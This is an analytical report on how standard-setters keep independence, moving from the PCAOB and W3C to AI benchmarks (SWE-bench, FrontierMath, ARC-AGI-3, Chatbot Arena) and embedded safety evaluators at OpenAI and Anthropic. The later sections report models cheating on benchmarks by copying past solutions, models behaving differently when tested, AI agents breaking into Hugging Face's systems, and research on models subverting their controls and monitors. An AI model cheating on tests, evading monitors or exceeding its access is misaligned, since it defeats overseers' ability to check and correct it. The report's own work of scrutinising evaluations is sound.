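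Republicans had put the plan to abolish the PCAOB in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Such a bill may only contain provisions that affect spending or revenue, and the Senate's nonpartisan rules adviser found that the plan did not qualify (CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*). To pass it outside a budget bill, supporters would in practice have needed 60 of the 100 senators. The PCAOB survived because of a procedural rule, and Congress never settled whether it should exist.

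### New leaders and a smaller budget

The SEC could change the PCAOB substantially without Congress. It forced Williams out in July 2025, and SEC Chair Atkins invited candidates for every seat on the board (Ho, *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*). Members have five-year terms, but a 2010 Supreme Court decision lets the SEC remove them at will. Earlier administrations had also replaced members.

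In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, 9.4% less than the year before. The fee on companies and brokers fell by 18.4%. According to the SEC (2026), the budget cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The new salaries were expected to be a little over $300,000, which implies that the chair had been earning about $670,000. Critics of the old salaries had a fair complaint, and the pay cuts need not weaken inspections. The overall budget cut is more likely to weaken them.

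A week later the SEC named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other members, leaving one member from the old board. Logothetis had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms. He retired in 2019, so he met the five-year rule for accountants who chair the board. His career gave him detailed knowledge of auditing, but also long ties to a firm the PCAOB inspects.

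In June 2026 the new PCAOB board proposed dropping parts of a quality-control standard that its predecessors had adopted in 2024. One part would have required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026). The proposal would save firms money but remove an outside check that did not depend on the PCAOB's inspectors.

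The SEC was also hiring for a new group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested that the PCAOB's leading role in enforcement might be moving to the SEC. It also reported an argument for such a move from the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl. By law, the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, and Hohl said audit firms drag them out to postpone bad publicity. Congress could also solve that problem by letting the PCAOB publish its charges earlier.

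The PCAOB has kept its enforcement division, which it reorganised into five specialised units on 10 November 2026 (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). It was also still proposing new rules that month. It therefore keeps its legal powers, although its leaders are now closer to the SEC chairman's view that oversight should cost less and burden companies less. Congress could revive the plan to abolish it.

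### The browser makers' own HTML

Unlike the PCAOB, which can punish auditors who ignore its standards, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) could not punish browser makers that ignored its own. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the W3C in 1994. Its members were companies, universities and other organisations that paid fees. It published the standard for HTML, but no law required anyone to follow it.

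Around 2000 the W3C turned from HTML to XHTML, a stricter language meant to be easier for software to process. Most existing web pages contained mistakes that browsers worked around. Under XHTML, a single mistake could stop a page from displaying. A planned second version was not compatible with existing pages, so designers would have had to rewrite them.

At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending the old HTML instead, but most of those who voted opposed it. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera started their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). Its specification described how browsers should handle faulty pages as well as correct ones, so that different browsers would display them the same way.

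At first most people used Microsoft's Internet Explorer rather than these companies' browsers. But their standard was easy to switch to, since old pages kept working. In 2007 the W3C resumed work on HTML, starting from the WHATWG's text, and it later abandoned the second version of XHTML. The two groups then disagreed about whether to update the text continually, as the WHATWG did, or publish numbered versions, as the W3C did. From 2012 their texts increasingly diverged.

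A web designer choosing between the W3C's text and the WHATWG's would look at which one browsers followed. Suppose 95% of a site's visitors use browsers that follow one text. A page that relies on a feature found only in the other will fail for those visitors, however good the feature is. A company making a new browser also has an incentive to copy existing ones, because otherwise its users will see broken pages. The W3C's text therefore added little where it matched the WHATWG's, and designers who followed it where the two differed risked writing pages that did not work.

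In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a separate HTML standard. Its members would contribute to the WHATWG's text, and the W3C could endorse versions of it. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla control the WHATWG's steering group. Anyone can suggest a change, but a new feature normally needs support from at least two browser makers.

In this case, authority moved toward firms. The W3C was only partly independent, because browser makers were among its fee-paying members, but its other members had a formal say in the HTML standard that they do not have in the WHATWG. The change also benefited designers, who got a single standard that matched the browsers, and the W3C had probably misjudged what they wanted. The risk is that a few companies can now block a feature that would help users but hurt their own business. That risk has grown since 2020, when Microsoft rebuilt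 its browser on software developed mainly by Google.

A similar walkout would have achieved much less in car safety, because Euro NCAP did not need manufacturers to adopt its standard.

### Which protections held

A compulsory fee protects a standards body from the companies that pay it, but not from the public authority that approves its budget. Dennis Beresford, who chaired FASB during the first dispute over stock options, worried in 2003 that its new fee might leave it more exposed to pressure from Washington. FASB already had the fee when it relaxed its fair-value rules in 2009, and the PCAOB had its own when the SEC cut its budget.

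Fixed terms did not protect the PCAOB's members, since the SEC could dismiss them at any time. FASB's members were more secure because a private foundation's trustees appointed them, but they gave way in 1994 when Congress threatened the whole board. A fixed term therefore protects members only if the authority seeking a different decision can neither dismiss them early nor abolish their positions.

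The PCAOB's statutory basis prevented its abolition in 2025, at least for the time being, because its opponents needed a new law and could not get one through the Senate. The SEC also could not take away the PCAOB's legal powers on its own. But a statute that gives another agency control over a body's appointments and money leaves that agency free to change how the body uses its powers.

Having several gatekeepers protected a standard-setter only when they disagreed. In 2004 the SEC and influential senators supported FASB while the House opposed it, and the House could not act alone. In 1994 the SEC's chairman, the Senate, the large accounting firms and many investors all wanted FASB to retreat, so none of them protected it. The IASB was weak in 2008 because it depended heavily on one gatekeeper.

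The W3C did keep its authority over one important set of standards, its guidelines for making websites accessible to people with disabilities. American federal rules and European procurement standards refer to them, so public bodies have to require that the software they buy meets them. Browser makers could write different guidelines, but a supplier to government would still have to meet the W3C's.

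## AI capability tests: who writes, runs and scores them

Browser makers chose which version of HTML to follow, and AI developers similarly choose which capability tests to report when they release a model. These tests, called benchmarks, consist of tasks and a method for scoring the answers. Outsiders write many of the best-known ones, but developers have kept some influence over most of them. Four examples show how differently the powers can be divided:

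| Power | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | FrontierMath (mathematics) | ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Academics wrote the tasks, and OpenAI helped to select them | Epoch AI, on commission from OpenAI | The ARC Prize Foundation | The website sets the rules, and users supply the questions |
| Running it | Anyone, including developers | Epoch AI, and OpenAI on the problems it can see | ARC Prize | The website |
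| Getting the evidence | All the tasks are public | OpenAI can see most problems and solutions | ARC Prize keeps the scored games back | Developers receive some of the users' questions and votes |
| Publishing the result | Anyone | Epoch AI and OpenAI | ARC Prize and OpenAI | The website, though developers could keep private tests out of view |

Customers may prefer a model with better scores, but none of these bodies can make a developer change or withhold a model. The power to impose consequences for test results has therefore shifted least from developers to independent bodies.

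### A coding test that OpenAI edited

Academic researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from a real bug or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the description and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. A computer then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the change solves the problem, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

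Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair. One required the model to produce a warning message with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion it could not read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the test's creators tried to remove such tasks. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which even one reviewer found a serious fault, which excluded 68.3% of them. They chose 500 of the rest, and the best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one.

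A company's scores would also rise if it deleted the tasks its models failed. OpenAI published the reviewers' judgements and offered some evidence against this explanation. Scores rose within each band of difficulty, as they should if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. But the new set was easier as well as fairer, since reviewers thought 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, compared with 9% of those in the new set.

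OpenAI also used SWE-bench to help assess the risk its models posed. In a risk assessment, an unfairly hard test would have made the company look better, because its models would have seemed less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were.

### Two withdrawals in five months

Developers commonly reported SWE-bench Verified scores until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped and urged others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required a particular way of writing the fix or checked for features missing from the task description.

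That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own AI tests, had earlier estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% and called it relatively low. The institute now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of the original fixes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

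A later result supports this concern. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% as of September 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Either many of those tasks were fairer than OpenAI thought, or the model had learned what the hidden tests required.

OpenAI's audit examined only tasks that its own model often failed, so it was well placed to find tests that rejected good code but likely to miss tests that accepted bad code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this second kind of error in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three of the Python projects to review code that had passed, and they would have rejected much of it. Maintainers can turn down working code because it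 is badly written, so not every rejection means the benchmark was wrong, but passing the tests clearly meant less than it seemed to.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had launched five months earlier. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) promised more varied tasks and code that models had not seen. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* objected the next day. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review:

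| Who reviewed the flagged tasks | Broken tasks | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers, five for each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every other task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

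OpenAI therefore helped to write one coding standard, then withdrew its support from that standard and from the successor it had chosen. It could do this without owning either standard because its recommendations influenced other developers. It could also pay for several engineers to review every task. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had audited all of SWE-bench Pro without help estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

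A developer has a motive to discredit a test on which its rivals do well. But OpenAI published examples that let others check its claims, and some of the faults it found had inflated its own scores. Its decision also did not bind anyone else, and Vals AI kept testing new models on SWE-bench Verified until scores were too high to tell the models apart.

### FrontierMath and its owner

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%. According to Fortune (2025), other models had scored less than 2%.

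On the same day, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had supported the project. Many of the mathematicians had not known this and had believed only Epoch would use their problems, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that drew attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train models on the problems.

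Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the funding before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. But the contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

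The conflict of interest came from OpenAI's control of the evidence, although OpenAI did not own or direct Epoch, and Epoch was free to publish a bad score. Several commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many experimental models and developing whichever does best. Its competitors have to wait for Epoch to test their models. OpenAI staff denied that the problems had guided the development of o3, but outsiders could not check this.

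The 50 held-back solutions were supposed to provide a check. The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. This is a weakness because the company could pay mathematicians to answer them, though that would be deliberate cheating rather than careless use of data.

Later results give little sign that access helped. In July 2025 Epoch added a set of even harder problems called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). Cheating would be expected to produce the opposite difference, though the numbers are too small to rule out some benefit from access.

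The problems were less reliable than either organisation had thought. In May 2026 Epoch announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The version it released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. At the time of release, Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, led on the corrected set (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

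Epoch also changed its terms with companies for a later project on unsolved problems. It sells access to the programs that check answers, and commits to offering that access uniformly and never exclusively (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*). One company therefore cannot buy an advantage over the others, but Epoch still depends partly on money from the industry it tests.

### The software around the model

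An AI model takes a test through a software set-up that gives it instructions and tools, runs its code, and limits how long it can work. The set-up can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI noted in a 2024 post that GPT-4's scores on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early set-up to 28.3% with a better one. When Epoch upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the scores of existing models rose significantly.

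ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar games whose rules and goals it has to work out by playing. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that created the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

Context is the text a model can take into account at one time. A long game can produce more text than will fit, so the software has to shorten the record of earlier moves or drop some of it. Suppose move 12 shows that a blue tile opens a door. Unless the software keeps that result in the record or in a good summary, the model may waste later moves rediscovering it.

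OpenAI described the test as saturated, meaning its model did too well for the score to be informative. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. Testing every model with the same software shows which does better with the same help, but may disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to work with different tools. Testing a model with its developer's software comes closer to showing what a customer could get from the product.

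Choosing the set-up is part of writing the standard, because the set-up determines what the test measures. The choice should depend on how the score will be used. A ranking needs the same conditions for everyone. A test of whether a model could do something dangerous should use the best set-up available, because an attacker would. ARC Prize kept control by running both versions itself and stating which score allows a fair comparison, so OpenAI's higher score did not replace the lower one.

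OpenAI ran its own version of the FrontierMath test. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the public o3 model scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, against the 25% OpenAI had announced the previous December. The two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have given the model better software or more computing time. OpenAI had also tested a different version of o3 from the one it later sold. Epoch had the same difficulty with a smaller model, o3-mini, and wrote, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*).

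Testers can also run different tasks from the same benchmark. Epoch found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, usually because the others would not run properly. Epoch leaves out 16 for the same reason. It calculated that leaving out those 16 could in theory change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, but for one model it checked, the difference was 0.1.

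Outsiders sometimes use a developer's score to check their own work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported SWE-bench Pro result for GPT-5.4 before testing other models (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it makes the developer's number the reference point.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, has no fixed questions, so developers cannot train a model to memorise the answers. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The website uses these votes, rather than a committee's judgement, to score each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

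Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the rules nonetheless favoured a few large companies. They analysed about two million comparisons involving 243 models. They also asked a sample of the website's anonymous models who had made them, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test several variants at once and did not have to publish the scores of those that did badly.

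Choosing the best of many scores produces a misleading result even if the variants are identical. Suppose 27 copies of a model all have a true score of 1,400, and luck in the voting gives measured scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 will score about 1,420 on average, compared with 1,400 for a competitor that enters the same model once.

The study also found unequal access to data. It estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) received 29.7% between them. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

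LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that every developer could submit as many variants as it liked, and that the public ranking only included models that people could use. It also pointed out that the related benchmark used an automatic judge rather than human votes. Its defence is strongest where the variants really differ, since a developer that tries 27 and releases the best has a better model. Collecting new votes after release would show how much of the lead was luck. But small companies may not be able to afford 27 variants, which would give them less chance of a high ranking under the same rules.

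Several Cohere employees co-wrote the study, which criticised Cohere's competitors. But the Llama 4 case gives independent reason for concern. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightened its rules and said Meta had not followed its policy as intended.

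LMArena became a company in 2025, raised $100 million and began selling evaluations to AI developers. It still gets its votes from the public, but some of the companies it ranks are now its customers. Credit-rating agencies took on a similar conflict of interest when they began charging the issuers they rated.

### Comparing models with cars

Crash testers could buy cars from dealers without asking the manufacturer. AI testers can also pay for access to a released model, but most models run on the developer's computers, so the developer receives every question and can change the model after the test. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of FrontierMath disagreed about whether a company would search its records for test questions. Some developers offer services that keep little or no customer data, but testers have to trust them to do so. A model with public weights is more like a car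 from a dealer, because a tester can run an unchanged copy privately.

An AI model that has seen a test's answers can pass without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Car manufacturers that know the details of a crash test can strengthen the parts it measures, but a weak cabin will still collapse. AI testers therefore have to keep their questions secret or write new ones. When questions are secret, fewer people can find mistakes. FrontierMath's errors lasted for about a year and a half before Epoch corrected them, whereas OpenAI, METR and a lone commenter could all examine the public coding tasks.

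Car ratings also depended on testers making the test harder as cars improved. AI testers have to do this much faster. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro ten months after the benchmark's launch, while Euro NCAP goes years between major revisions. Replacing questions so often requires steady funding, and AI testing has no equivalent of the insurers who pay for American crash tests. Public money covers part of the gap. Epoch said in a post copied by Lightnews that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded Epoch's evaluations.

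Unlike a car maker seeking five stars, an AI company does not always want a high score. High scores help it advertise a model, but OpenAI writes that benchmark results also inform its decisions about deployment and safety. A score that shows a dangerous capability may oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release. The developer then has less reason to use the test set-up that produces the model's best performance, and a public ranking gives it no incentive to do so.

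AI capability tests most clearly fail to meet the condition on timing. OpenAI announced its FrontierMath result for o3 in December 2024, and Epoch could not test the public model until the following April. Euro NCAP also had to wait until a car was on sale to test it, but the manufacturer could not publish a Euro NCAP score from its own test track months earlier.

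## Outside safety evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal models, data and staff. Such an assessor would not have had to wait for o3's release to test it, as Epoch AI did. Before 2026, outsiders who tested unreleased models mostly did so by invitation, shortly before release. Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-level access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Both companies still decide who comes in, and OpenAI also decides much of what its assessors see.

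### Tests by invitation

METR published its first report on unreleased models, covering GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. It lists 15 model evaluation reports up to September 2026, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR could evaluate them without the developers' cooperation.

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models before release. OpenAI describes its agreements with them as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as well as the versions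 it planned to release (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

Testers often had little time. METR was concerned that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than an earlier model, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Companies could also release a model after a tester declined to reach a conclusion about it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic still released.

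Access varied by project. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some testers of GPT-5 a version with fewer safeguards. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI ran its own experiments to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It then asked outsiders to review its methods, because few outsiders had the resources to repeat the experiments.

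The same document includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts. Testers had to submit any research publication for written approval. The contract treated as confidential the outputs of unreleased models, anything the tester discovered by using them, and the contract's own terms. A tester who found a serious problem in a model that was never released might therefore have been barred from publishing either the finding or the clause that kept it secret. OpenAI says it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo published reports under this system. But the right to block publication, which the NASD also had over one economist's work, can influence what a researcher writes even if the sponsor never uses it.

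Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model misses important risks. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot check those. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument. The first two reasons are still strong, because more time with the finished model would not address them.

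### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. They were given two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even if all three attended every day, they had only 18 working days between them.

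The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand.

Mother Jones took this as a sign that the study was incomplete. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the criticism rests on limits that the researchers stated themselves. The researchers would have needed AI tools to get through this much material however long they stayed. More time would have let them check more of the results by hand, and OpenAI controlled the length of their visit.

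METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and others have given it access and free use of their models. OpenAI therefore could not threaten to withhold a fee, but METR still needed OpenAI's permission for access.

METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the terms were restrictive. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expected more transparency in future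 evaluations.

### Two pledges and an argument over terms

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to control the pace of frontier AI, starting with embedded evaluators, and promised that Anthropic would admit them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day. He promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

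Neither pledge settled what an evaluator could see or publish, and both sides soon proposed rules. On 22 September, OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions, where it mainly protects the company's reputation.

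A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. It proposed that each assessment try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. In mid-October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

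The main disagreement was over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since a detail of how a company trains its models can be useful to competitors and also relevant to assessing the risk.

OpenAI also dismissed some employees in October. Two former members of staff linked the dismissals to contact with evaluators, and OpenAI denied any such link. Outsiders cannot easily test either account. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing, though he helps AI whistleblowers and so is not a neutral observer. Even without proof of a link, staff who suspect that candour could get them fired will tell evaluators less in interviews.

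### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic set out its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it does not reveal the content.

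Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Those inspectors have similar daily access but more authority, because a bank cannot choose them or ask them to leave, and their regulator can penalise the bank.

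METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second.

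SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. A company that says it "works with outside evaluators" could therefore mean anything from a six-person team with a right to publish to a review of one chapter that needs the company's approval.

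On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern that leading companies were getting close to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, and some people called for regulation in response. Anthropic had already published its own figures on the subject, so the report was not a complete surprise to the public. Still, it shows that METR could publish on a sensitive topic within weeks of the October announcement.

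### Scope and team approval at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Its protocol covers scope, the on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' announcements are more specific and differ a good deal from one another.

Apollo has a team of six and four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its subject as subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment (the training that makes it behave as intended) or the controls on it. Apollo will test four claims:

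1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims make it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result, because one clear case of subversion during internal use would disprove the third claim. Apollo had itself proposed this kind of design in September. However, risks outside the four claims go untested. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, rather than only checking an approach the company chose in advance.

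According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to see relevant code, datasets and the results of training runs, along with the available reasoning and rewards, and to query model checkpoints. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

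METR's first assessment will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This freedom is valuable, and the largest run is a sensible place to start. However, OpenAI describes its plans with METR less firmly than its plans with the other assessors. It "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR and had agreed the second, of its monitors, only provisionally. It also acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

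Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the shortest stay. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to many transcripts from earlier training and tests. Transluce can also use some of its own tools. It can request further access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals by OpenAI.

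Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will help them monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. The work may make models safer, but an organisation that helps to fix a model is badly placed to judge whether the fix was good enough.

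OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee in advance, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable when visitors will see valuable secrets, and Reuters reported that AI companies worry evaluators could take those secrets to a rival. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a researcher who has criticised it, and cite confidentiality as the reason. A list of permitted grounds for rejection, with an appeal to someone outside the company, would protect secrets with less risk of abuse.

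Critics compared this with Altman's pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both statements can be true, because assessors can have deep access to a few tools and models and still have much less access than an employee.

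### Interviews and attestation

Employees can tell an assessor what to look for, including things the company didn't write down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She thought only two of the four assessors could talk to employees, and objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

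That reply covers cases where the assessor knows whom to ask. It helps less when an employee has bad news, because the employee would have to tell the employer about the conversation before it could properly begin. After the October dismissals, some employees would probably say nothing. METR proposed private interviews for this situation, and Anthropic's encouragement to share information with METR is at least a step toward them.

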